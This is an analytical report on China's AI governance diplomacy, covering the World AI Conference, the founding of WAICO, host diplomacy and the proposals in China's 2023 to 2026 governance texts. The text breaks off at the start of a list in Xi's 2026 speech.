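# China's international AI governance forums: what they propose, how they serve diplomacy, and the claim that AI is a global public good

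## The forums and how they came about

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual conference and trade exhibition on artificial intelligence in Shanghai. Several ministries of China's central government organize it with national science bodies and the city government. Researchers, company executives, investors and officials attend, and the programme includes speeches, panels, exhibitions, competitions and prizes. Since 2024 it has also included the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, where representatives of governments and international organizations present their AI policies. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organization distinct from the conference.

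### An industry event, 2018 to 2023

In July 2017 China's government published its first national strategy devoted to AI, the New Generation AI Development Plan. It described AI as a new source of economic growth and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, traces the World AI Conference (WAIC) back to that plan. Shanghai adopted its own measures three months after the national plan, and the city's action plan for 2019–2021 listed the WAIC among several "hub-type innovation platforms" for attracting talent and capital from around the world.

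The first organizers were typical of an industry event. TechNode (2018), a news site on Chinese technology, listed the state planning commission, the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator, the national academies of sciences and of engineering, and the Shanghai government, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The list did not include the Foreign Ministry. The conference ran from 17 to 19 September 2018, and much of the advance announcement was about a contest in human-computer interaction, driverless vehicles, medicine and robots. The speech-technology company iFlytek hosted the human-computer interaction branch, and the American chipmaker Intel guided the robot competition.

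Official language already included governance in 2018. In a letter to that year's opening, Xi Jinping wrote, as Thome reports, that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries would have to explore them together. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries, has supported the conference since 2018. But *WAIC*, UNIDO's record of its own part in the conference, lists mostly commercial activities for the early editions. In 2020, for example, UNIDO's Shanghai office ran a roadshow of more than 20 AI projects. By 2021 the organizers were those of 2018 plus one more science association, and the Foreign Ministry was still not among them.

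### The intergovernmental meeting of 2024

UNIDO's *WAIC 2024* (2024) lists the Foreign Ministry first among the hosts, ahead of the planning commission. That year the event became the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, presented the plan to the press in June. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), the new meeting would include a forum, chaired by a representative of the Ministry of Science and Technology, where government officials and leaders of international organizations would set out their policy positions. So the diplomats joined the ministries that already ran the conference rather than replacing them.

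A change in China's diplomacy probably explains the timing. Nine months earlier, Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first general statement on how states should govern AI internationally, and the ministry now needed somewhere to promote it. When its spokesperson, Mao Ning, announced that Premier Li Qiang would attend, she said the conference aimed to "develop an open, fair and effective governance mechanism" (State Council, 2024). Li had spoken at the 2019 conference, when he was the Communist Party's secretary for Shanghai.

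The trade fair remained large after the diplomatic meeting was added. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports about 80 countries and international organizations at the High-Level Meeting, more than 1,100 companies at the conference, and 32 project agreements with a total investment of 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion). These are the host's figures, and the agreements are signed intentions, so actual spending may be lower. Xi attended for the first time that year. Before the opening, Sun, by then the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said that China had built a platform for international exchange "on the basis of the World AI Conference" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That description is fair, since the conference was already an industrial exhibition that drew foreign visitors before it acquired a diplomatic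 meeting.

### From an initiative to a treaty

Four steps lead from China's first general statement to the new organization.

| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping announces China's general position on international AI governance at the Belt and Road Forum. |
| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | The WAIC organizers release a statement on AI development, safety and governance at the opening of the renamed conference. |
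| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China issues a 13-point plan at the WAIC, where Li Qiang also proposes a world AI cooperation organization. |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | Representatives of 29 states sign the founding treaty in Shanghai. |

China took the first step at the Belt and Road Forum rather than at the WAIC. The forum gathers countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, many of them developing countries that Chinese officials later courted for WAICO. Within days China also sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General, enclosed with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

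The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offered to "support discussions within the United Nations framework" on founding an international institution to govern AI. The proposal that led to WAICO came instead from the Chinese premier at a Chinese conference, according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. The resulting body is outside the UN system, as the Chinese business news service Caixin Global (2026) pointed out. Chinese officials do not present this as a change of course. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the treaty, which commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), but that commitment does not make the organization answerable to the UN.

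### Other venues in China

The World Internet Conference is older than the WAIC and has fewer hosts. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, has run it with the government of Zhejiang province in the town of Wuzhen since 2014. Company heads and officials attend, and the conference usually produces initiatives and statements on internet policy, some of them contested. A standing international organization has also supported it since 2022. In October 2024 its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, announced a specialized committee on AI, the conference's first permanent branch on a single subject, according to China Daily (2024). The Cyberspace Administration also helps run the WAIC, as one of the nine hosts that UNIDO listed for 2024.

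Workshops on capacity building are smaller and more practical. Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. China and the United Nations co-hosted the first workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, and the city government organized it. *World-Class Platform for AI Cooperation and Exchange* (Yuan, 2025), a China Daily feature, describes it as a follow-up to the Shanghai Declaration and reports that officials and experts from nearly 40 countries attended. They came to exchange experience and had no joint text to negotiate.

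At regional summits, by contrast, the text is the main product. In 2025, China hosted the Tianjin summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes Russia, India and several Central Asian states. The leaders adopted a separate statement on AI, which affirmed that "all countries have equal rights to develop and use artificial intelligence" (translation by Lingua Sinica). The Foreign Ministry's 2023 initiative contains nearly the same sentence, but in Tianjin a defined group of governments adopted it as their position, which had not happened with any WAIC document up to then.

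Some Chinese AI events have little to do with diplomacy. The city governments of Tianjin and Chongqing host the World Intelligence Expo, an industrial exhibition with more than 700 exhibitors in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China showcases AI innovation and global cooperation at World Intelligence Expo 2026* (2026).

### What a state commits itself to

Attending a conference does not commit a government to anything. The host may close the event with a chair's statement, a summary that the chair issues on their own authority and that no participant has to sign. The 2026 WAIC ended this way. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 numbered points, most of them phrased as "we should", and a preamble listing what "the Conference" notes, recognizes and calls for.

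A declaration carries more weight if specific governments have endorsed it. China, the United States, Britain and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023, according to *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Signing is a political promise that no court can enforce, but other governments can cite it if a signatory breaks it.

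The Shanghai Declaration does not show which states agreed to it. The city's published version, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeatedly uses the phrase "we agree" but does not list the states included in "we", and its closing lines look forward to "positive responses from governments". Thome refers to the declaration's "signatories", but the published text names none, so a reader cannot tell from it which governments besides China's support the wording. The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan make a smaller claim, since both are proposals from China to others.

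A treaty creates obligations under international law, but usually not when a state signs it. For most treaties, a state is bound by the full text only once it ratifies, after completing its own constitutional procedure. Until then, a signatory must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but has few other obligations. The interval can be long. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and the same register, with entries as late as June 2026, shows no ratification by either. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2025).

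States normally create an international organization by treaty. It has organs, staff and rules of membership, so it can keep working between conferences. How far it can bind its members depends on the powers they gave it, which can vary even within one organization. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every member must apply, while the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, considers the possibility that it could produce binding rules, or "hard law", and adds that these could take the form of principles and guidelines without a further treaty. WAICO was still choosing its leadership after the signing, so for now its members have a treaty and a seat in Shanghai, but no common rules on AI.

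### The venues outside China

WAICO joins many other bodies that work on AI governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) distinguishes existing organizations that took up AI from new frameworks that governments created for it. The AI summits belong to the second group. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, with China present, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019 and now hosts the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments pool research and policy advice. China belongs to neither, but it is a member of the G20, which endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of European states, produced the convention described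 above, the first binding treaty on AI. China has not signed it and, according to the Council of Europe's guidance, could accede only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. The United Nations is the only one of these organizations with nearly universal membership. China is active there, and in the 2026 Chair's Statement it backed the UN's two new AI bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to discuss policy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

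Natorski finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant of these frameworks. Most developing countries are not OECD members and did not help draft the European convention. Chinese officials point to this when recruiting members for WAICO. SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) as developing countries' counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI. By its count, eight more states joined soon after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37 members, most of them in Asia and Africa.

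## How hosting a conference serves diplomacy

Chinese officials and scholars openly discuss what a government gains from hosting international meetings. They call the practice "host diplomacy", and one of its main aims is "discourse power".

### Two Chinese terms

Host diplomacy (主场外交, *zhuchang waijiao*) literally means diplomacy on one's home ground, as in sport. Foreign Minister Wang Yi introduced the term in early 2014, when China was about to host two large summits, one on Asian security and one on the Asia-Pacific economy. *Host diplomacy for a new world order* (Jia 2017), a comment article in China Daily, applies the term only where the host can set an agenda that other participants find attractive and are willing to support.

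*China's "Host Diplomacy"* (2015), a paper from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, says that a government practises host diplomacy only if it plans the agenda, proceedings and effects of an event to advance its national interests, as well as providing the venue. The paper advises the host to settle the topics early, publish a final document that serves its own interests, arrange bilateral meetings around the main event, and use the press and think tanks to spread the results. It treats the number of countries attending and the rank of their representatives as measures of the host's influence. But it later says that success depends on whether participants carry out the final documents, which is a much harder test.

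Xi Jinping now hosts foreign leaders more often than he travels abroad. According to data compiled by the South China Morning Post, his trips are well below their pre-pandemic level, while leaders' visits to China have recovered strongly.

Discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*) is harder to translate, because *quan* means both "right" and "power" (The Japan Times, 2021). The term covers both the right to speak and the ability to make others listen. *Discourse Power*, Chen's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Communist Party language, traces the term's history. Before 2012, Chinese writers used it only occasionally, sometimes about art or the car industry. The idea became more urgent after the 2008 unrest in Tibet, when officials and scholars blamed foreign criticism on China's weak discourse power. In 2021, Xi told the Politburo that China needed international discourse power to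 match its national strength and status.

Hosting a conference is a convenient way for China to start getting other countries to use vocabulary that favours it. As host, it can put a phrase into the opening speech and the closing document while foreign officials are in the room. Those officials may not use the phrase at home, but outsiders can check whether they do.

### Who came to Shanghai in July 2026, and who did not

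A host first decides whom to invite and at what rank. China sent its president to the 2026 opening, after sending its premier to the previous two, according to Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping to attend World AI Conference for first time*. With the president there, other heads of state and government could attend as his equals. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening. A photograph in Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) shows that Dilma Rousseff, who heads the New Development Bank, the lender founded by the BRICS countries, also attended.

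The Shanghai Municipal Government counted official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations at the conference, and 1,568 experts, of whom 432 were foreign guest speakers. Because the 102 includes international organizations, fewer than 102 governments were represented. The city did not break down the foreign speakers by country, so its figures don't show how many came from the United States and Europe.

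Prominent Americans had attended earlier editions. Elon Musk debated Alibaba founder Jack Ma in 2019, and later speakers included former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Thome notes that none of the Western technologists and former officials who had come before attended in 2026, though Kissinger had died in 2023. American sponsorship had also been falling for years. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division were main sponsors in 2019, but by 2023 the only American sponsor was the chipmaker Qualcomm, one tier lower, according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*.

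American companies continued to come as exhibitors. Tesla, Google, Amazon's cloud division and Cisco demonstrated products at the 2025 conference (Zhu, 2025). American executives also attend other conferences in China. At the business summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Shenzhen in November 2026, US companies were the largest foreign group, with nearly a fifth of the foreign participants, according to organizers' figures reported in *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026). Musk was due to travel there with President Trump. But the United States belongs to APEC, and the summit is about business in general. A Chinese conference on AI governance is probably more awkward for an American executive to attend, especially in a year when China is founding an organization without the United States.

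The Chinese side has also kept its distance. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Thome does not report whether the missing Americans declined an invitation or were never invited.

A host also controls who can enter. In 2015 the organizers of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen refused entry to reporters from The New York Times. *US delegation snubs Apec meeting in Macau* (Dang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a dispute over visas led Washington to withhold senior officials from an APEC tourism meeting in Macau. The Americans complained of "arbitrary and targeted" treatment. Control over entry therefore carries a risk for the host, because guests who feel badly treated can stay away and attract press coverage by doing so.

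### The agenda, the text and the timing

The organizers could hardly have scripted all of the roughly 160 forums held over the four days, but they had more control over the opening ceremony. Xi spoke there on building a "just and equitable system" for AI governance and made four points, on innovation, security, cultural exchange and international cooperation. Under security, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The phrase is aimed at American limits on technology exports, though Xi named no country. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the foreign leaders "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi".

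The conference closed with a chair's statement, which nobody had to sign. The host therefore ran no risk of a public refusal, but the statement is weak evidence of what the other governments think.

The order of events also favoured the host. The founding states signed the WAICO treaty on Thursday 16 July, Xi gave a banquet that evening, and on Friday morning he could present the organization as already founded. If the signing had come last, journalists would have spent the conference asking who would sign.

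On the same Thursday, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The company said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and was the largest open-weight model in the world. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that the model's performance approached that of Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. The US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

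It is unknown whether officials had any say in the release date, and a company has its own reasons to launch a product when the industry is gathered in Shanghai. The weights were not yet available at the launch. Moonshot had scheduled the download for 27 July, a week after the conference closed, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). Still, the launch suited the hosts' message. In Nikkei Asia's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, argued that China saw a chance to present itself to emerging countries as the steadier partner while American export controls on Anthropic's models remained uncertain.

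### Meetings, deals and the record

The meetings on the margins of the conference had little to do with AI. Thailand and Cambodia had fought along their border late in 2025, and Nikkei Asia called it unusual that both prime ministers were present. Xi met each of them separately on 17 July. He urged them to settle the dispute through dialogue, offered China's help, and asked both to cooperate against online gambling and telephone fraud. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said in Global Times' *Head-of-state diplomacy shines at WAIC, fostering ties and advancing global governance consensus* (2026) that the relaxed atmosphere of a technology conference made such a subject easier to handle, and described a model in which technology provides the platform and diplomacy takes the leading role.

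That may well be right, and it makes the guest list harder to interpret. Each prime minister had a reason to see Xi even without any interest in Chinese ideas on AI. A third meeting, with Guterres, was mainly about China's support for the United Nations.

Other visitors come for business. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), the trade fair had 4,486 exhibits and attracted 177 large procurement delegations. The city estimated "intended purchases" at 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion), a quarter more than the year before. These figures have little to do with diplomacy. The 32 investment agreements signed at the close were all for projects in Shanghai, and the largest plan that the city mentioned, worth 25 billion yuan, came from the Shanghai branch of a Chinese state telephone company. Much of the conference's commercial value thus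 goes to Shanghai, which has hosted it since 2018. That would be reason enough for the city to continue even without any diplomatic benefit.

After the conference, the host publishes its own record of what foreign leaders said. The Foreign Ministry merged their speeches into one paragraph in which "the participating leaders" praised China and hoped for WAICO's success. Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026) covers the speakers individually and reports Anutin's statement that emerging economies must contribute to AI and not merely consume technology developed elsewhere. The ministry's paragraph omits this point, which could apply to Chinese technology as much as to American. Global Times reports that Guterres promised the UN would oppose "hegemonic bullying", but the expression is typical of Chinese diplomacy, so the UN's own account of the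 meeting would be better evidence of what he said.

Accounts of China's hosting also circulate abroad. In August 2026 the Botswana government's news site carried a Xinhua feature on Xi as a host of world leaders, *Xiplomacy Hosting the world building the future* (2026). Thome cites the organizers' claim that the conference's online audience grew from about 253 million in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024, and takes it as a sign that China's pitch is working. Two billion people would be a quarter of the world's population, so the figure is more likely a count of views, including repeated and very short ones. It also doesn't show what viewers thought of the speeches.

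### The Wuzhen precedent

China had tried to use a conference to gain influence before. The first World Internet Conference met in Wuzhen from 19 to 21 November 2014, under Lu Wei, then head of the Cyberspace Administration. At 11 p.m. the night before the last day, somebody pushed a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under the guests' hotel doors. Corrections had to reach the organizing committee by 8 a.m., and many guests had already checked out, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees' hotel room doors*.

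The draft had nine points, most of them uncontroversial, such as more bandwidth for developing countries and the protection of minors. The main problem was the second, which called for respect for the "Internet sovereignty of all countries", meaning each state's right to govern the internet within its borders as it sees fit. Many of the foreign guests worked instead in the multistakeholder system, in which engineers, companies and civic groups make decisions about the internet together with governments.

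Izumi Aizu, a guest and researcher at Tama University in Tokyo, would not put his name to the hosts' text. He explained why in a letter to the organizing committee, which Mueller (2014), in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*, forwarded in full to a mailing list of internet specialists. Aizu thanked his hosts and said he had enjoyed the conference and agreed with its theme. But he called the overnight deadline impossible and objected that the draft mentioned neither the multistakeholder approach nor the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

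Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, recalls in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* that hardly anyone signed the draft when asked. The organizers did not mention it on the final day, and The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) printed it with the remark that it "was never adopted".

In 2015 Xi attended in person, and the organizing committee avoided the problem by issuing a "Wuzhen Initiative" as its own proposal. *Wuzhen Initiative*, DigiChina's English translation, reports that more than 2,000 representatives from over 120 countries and regions were present. A hasty reader could assume that they all supported the proposal. The 2024 Shanghai Declaration gives the same impression because it uses "we" without identifying who that is.

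Famous guests kept coming to Wuzhen for a while, and Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google were the main attractions in 2017. A year later, *Grand internet vision is starting to ring hollow* (Macau Daily Times, 2018) judged that the conference's promises of digital openness were not being kept and that China's internet was more censored than ever.

In July 2022 the conference became an international organization with its headquarters in Beijing. Its founders were the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators worldwide, two Chinese internet agencies, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and a Chinese laboratory. The China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022) predicted that the Cyberspace Administration would run the secretariat from within, behind committees with foreign members. The World Internet Conference's *About Us* (2024) reported 140 members from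 around 30 countries. These members are institutions, companies and individuals, whereas WAICO's are states. They come from about a quarter as many countries as the 120 that the conference counted among its visitors in 2015, when taking part only required attending for three days.

Komaitis concluded in 2022 that no Chinese internet institution was having a major effect on policy internationally. China still had to work through the older bodies it had hoped to displace, including the Internet Engineering Task Force and ICANN, which manages domain names. Eight years of conferences had attracted attendees and publicity and eventually produced an organization, but they had given China little power over the internet's rules.

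One difficulty with this verdict is that state control of the internet did spread in those years, to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to authoritarian states. Wuzhen would count as a great success if it had caused this, but similar policies are not enough to show that other governments learned them from China. Those governments had domestic reasons to block content and shut down networks, and Komaitis found very few willing to recognize China's model as such.

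### Basu's argument about norms and institutions

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, argues that China is changing how it conducts AI diplomacy. Until now China has gained influence mainly by exporting equipment and the related technical standards. Under China's Digital Silk Road programme, Chinese companies supplied 5G networks and facial recognition systems to countries on several continents, often more cheaply than Western competitors. A country whose networks use Huawei equipment depends on Huawei for maintenance and upgrades, which gives China leverage regardless of that country's diplomats' views on AI governance.

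Basu sees China adding to its exports an effort to shape the norms and institutions of AI governance. He expects it to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations. In his account, the two efforts support each other because exports increase China's material power and the diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. American withdrawal from several bodies on digital rights and cyber policy gives China more room to exert influence.

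In July 2026, two months after Basu's essay appeared, 29 states, most of them developing countries, signed the new organization's founding treaty. The signing supports his argument about institutions, though it makes one caveat out of date, that developing countries had not backed the new institutional architecture. Basu also thinks these countries are unlikely to adopt China's state-controlled vision wholesale, because many of them value human rights safeguards and want to deal with several powers at once. That doubt still stands, since countries can join an organization that offers training and technology without giving up either aim.

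Wuzhen fits the word "pivot" less well. China tried to establish a norm with the 2014 draft and to build an institution with the 2022 organization, both while it was exporting networks. Basu draws lessons from China's cyber diplomacy but presents exports as its main instrument in the past. It would be more accurate to say that China has pursued norms for more than a decade and has lately had more success with AI than it had with the internet. The procedure was also better this time, because governments had a year between Li Qiang's proposal and the signing, while the guests at Wuzhen had one night to consider the 2014 draft.

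Exports have not become less important either. Procurement delegations and diplomats both attended the 2026 conference, where Xi's speech combined governance principles with offers of training and a weather-warning system. This fits Basu's remark that the two efforts are sides of one coin, and is a reason to read "pivot" as a widening of China's methods.

His prediction about the United Nations has not yet been confirmed or refuted. It would be wrong if countries that joined WAICO kept voting there as they had before.

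### What attendance shows, and better evidence

A president who flies to Shanghai considers good relations with China worth a day or two of limited time. A rising number of delegations over several years, counted the same way each time, would suggest that governments take the conference more seriously. But attendance cannot show that they agree with the host's proposals, as Aizu's letter makes clear.

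Steps that require more commitment from a government are better evidence of its support, and fewer governments take them. In 2026 the city counted 102 countries and organizations at the conference and about 80 at the High-Level Meeting, while 29 states signed the treaty. These counts fit that pattern, though they are not strictly comparable because only the last consists purely of states.

The most direct evidence of China's discourse power is other governments copying its wording, but the wording has to be distinctive. If another government's strategy used "people-centred", as Xi did in July, that would not show that it had copied China, because a UN summit on the information society had adopted the same language by 2005. "Overstretching the national security concept" would be better evidence. The Tianjin summit statement includes a sentence on equal rights from China's 2023 initiative,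 but China hosted that summit, and the sentence would count for more in a text that other governments drafted at a meeting elsewhere.

Votes are informative when they are recorded and the text is contested. Basu notes that the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building by consensus in 2024. The consensus shows that no state objected strongly enough to block it, but it does not show which states were keen supporters and which were indifferent. Comparing how states voted before and after joining WAICO would reveal more, provided the comparison included similar states that did not join. Without them, one might credit WAICO with friendships that had led governments to join.

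Adopted standards take longer to produce than conference documents and are harder to reverse. If a foreign regulator writes a Chinese technical specification into law, or a ministry requires suppliers to follow it, companies have to change their products, which they don't have to do if the specification only appears in a conference document.

The last kind of evidence is money, which is the easiest to misread because announcements come long before payments. For the trade fair, the useful figures would be the share of the 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases that buyers had paid a year later, and how much of that money came from abroad. For WAICO, the useful figure would be how much members other than China contributed. Governments that pay for an organization's staff and programmes expect to use it, whereas a budget that came almost entirely from China would mainly show how much China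 wanted the organization to exist.

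## What the declarations and action plans propose

China's texts on AI governance include the 2023 initiative, the 2024 declaration, the 2025 action plan and, from July 2026, Xi Jinping's opening speech and a plan on AI ethics. In most of them China urges faster development of AI, more help for poorer countries and respect for each government's right to set its own rules. Very few passages are specific enough that a government could clearly fail to carry them out.

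### Eleven suggestions in 2023

The initiative consists of a preamble and eleven suggestions, most of them meant for all countries. Several deal with relations between states. They call for anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and for all countries to have equal rights to AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". China also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi announced the initiative.

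Other suggestions concern safety and fairness. According to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and keep them under human control. The initiative also calls on governments to test AI according to its level of risk, protect personal data and set up ethics reviews. It calls on "major countries" to be careful in developing and using military AI, which is its only request aimed at a group of states that plainly includes China.

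The initiative identifies some actors, but only by type. It specifies no deadline or sum of money. It proposes a system for testing AI products, but no way to check whether a country follows the initiative.

### A milder declaration in 2024

*China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the Shanghai Declaration as meant to extend and implement the 2023 principles. The description is accurate about extending them. The declaration has five parts, on development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life, and some of the subjects are new. The version from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office includes a promise to limit AI's effects on employment, a plan to involve the public in decisions through consultations and surveys, and the use of AI in elderly care. It also supports the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI governance, whereas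 in 2023 China had only backed discussions at the UN about a new institution.

The declaration also drops military AI, monopolies, coercive measures and exclusive groups of states. The nearest phrase is a request to "avoid technical barriers". A government can criticize a rival in its own initiative, but the declaration's tone is probably milder because its sentences begin with "we" and it was issued at a conference with many foreign guests, who had to be able to tolerate the wording.

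The declaration uses firmer verbs than the initiative, with "we resolve" and "we decide" in place of "we should". But according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), the city of Shanghai released the text, and a city cannot commit a state to a foreign policy. The declaration lists no signatories, so it assigns no tasks to anyone in particular, and it includes no deadlines, funding or checks. A government could therefore welcome it and never hold a public consultation on AI without breaking any identifiable promise.

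### The 13 points of 2025

*A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article in China Daily, presents the action plan as a joint initiative of China and "global partners" with 13 "concrete measures". The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), names no partners, and some of its measures are more concrete than others.

| Point | Main requests | Who should act |
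|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | Faster digital infrastructure, wider use of AI | Everyone, from governments to individual citizens |
| 2. Innovation | International research platforms, fewer technology barriers | Not specified |
| 3. Industry | AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and other fields | Not specified |
| 4. Infrastructure | Clean power, data centres, a common standard system for computing power | Not specified |
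| 5. Open ecosystem | Open-source communities, shared technical documentation | Governments, industry and academia |
| 6. Data | Cross-border data flows, better datasets, privacy, less bias | Not specified |
| 7. Energy and environment | Standards for AI's energy and water use | Not specified |
| 8. Standards | Dialogue among standards bodies, less algorithmic bias | Standards bodies and industry |
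| 9. Public sector | Reliable AI in public services, regular safety assessments | Public authorities |
| 10. Safety | Risk assessment, testing, shared information on threats | Not specified |
| 11. United Nations | Carrying out the UN's digital compact, support for two new UN bodies | UN members, by implication |
| 12. Capacity building | Training, joint laboratories, shared infrastructure | "Leading countries in AI" |
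| 13. Many participants | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials | Companies, think tanks and forums |

None of the 13 points sets a deadline for results, provides money or includes a test of whether a country has complied. They are not very concrete, though some have more content than others.

Point 9 places the clearest duty on governments, which should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as health care, education and transport, and strictly protect privacy. The plan leaves open how often the assessments should happen, who would do them and whether the public would see the results.

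Point 5 matters most to developers with little money. It favours open-source software, whose code others can reuse and change, and the sharing of documentation that programmers need to connect their own software to a model. But it limits open sharing to "non-sensitive technology resources". Each government decides for itself what is sensitive, and the United States defends its chip controls on the ground that the technology is sensitive.

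Point 6 has a similar exception. It proposes that data flow in a way that is "lawful, orderly and free" and that countries explore a global platform for sharing it. A government with strict limits on data exports, such as China's, could accept this without changing its rules.

Point 12 is aimed at the countries most advanced in AI, which are chiefly China and the United States. Besides training and laboratories, it proposes platforms through which countries would accept each other's safety assessments. A small country could then avoid repeating an expensive test if it trusted the foreign testers.

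The standards in points 4 and 7 could eventually supply the missing tests, such as a limit on water use that a data centre can be checked against. But someone has to write the standards first, and the plan does not say who.

### What became of point 11

Point 11 of China's plan urges states to honour the Global Digital Compact and to help start two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The compact is an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. Point 11 is the easiest point to track because readers can check whether the two bodies exist.

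On 30 July 2025, four days after the plan appeared, China's representative wrote to the Secretary-General to draw attention to it, and the General Assembly circulated the letter as a document (United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, in Spanish). During the same annual session, the Assembly set up the scientific panel of 40 experts through resolution 79/325. According to Yao's *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Global Dialogue started in September 2025 and held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where participants discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

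China can fairly say that this part of its plan came true, but it is much harder to say that the plan contributed, because UN members had already agreed to create both bodies in the 2024 compact, ten months earlier. China was asking them to do what they had promised. The rest of point 11, on narrowing the digital divide and building a fair system of digital governance, has no defined end point by which to judge it.

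Point 8, which supports a role for three international standards bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission), is at an earlier stage. On 17 July 2026 a forum at the WAIC began drafting global guidelines on "industrial embodied intelligence", meaning AI in factory robots and other machines. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) lists perception, planning, cooperation between machines and interaction with people among the subjects. It will be more accurate to call the guidelines global if one of the three bodies, or a regulator outside China, adopts them.

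### The speech and the ethics plan of July 2026

Xi's speech at the 2026 opening has a different structure from the action plan. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, offered four "observations":

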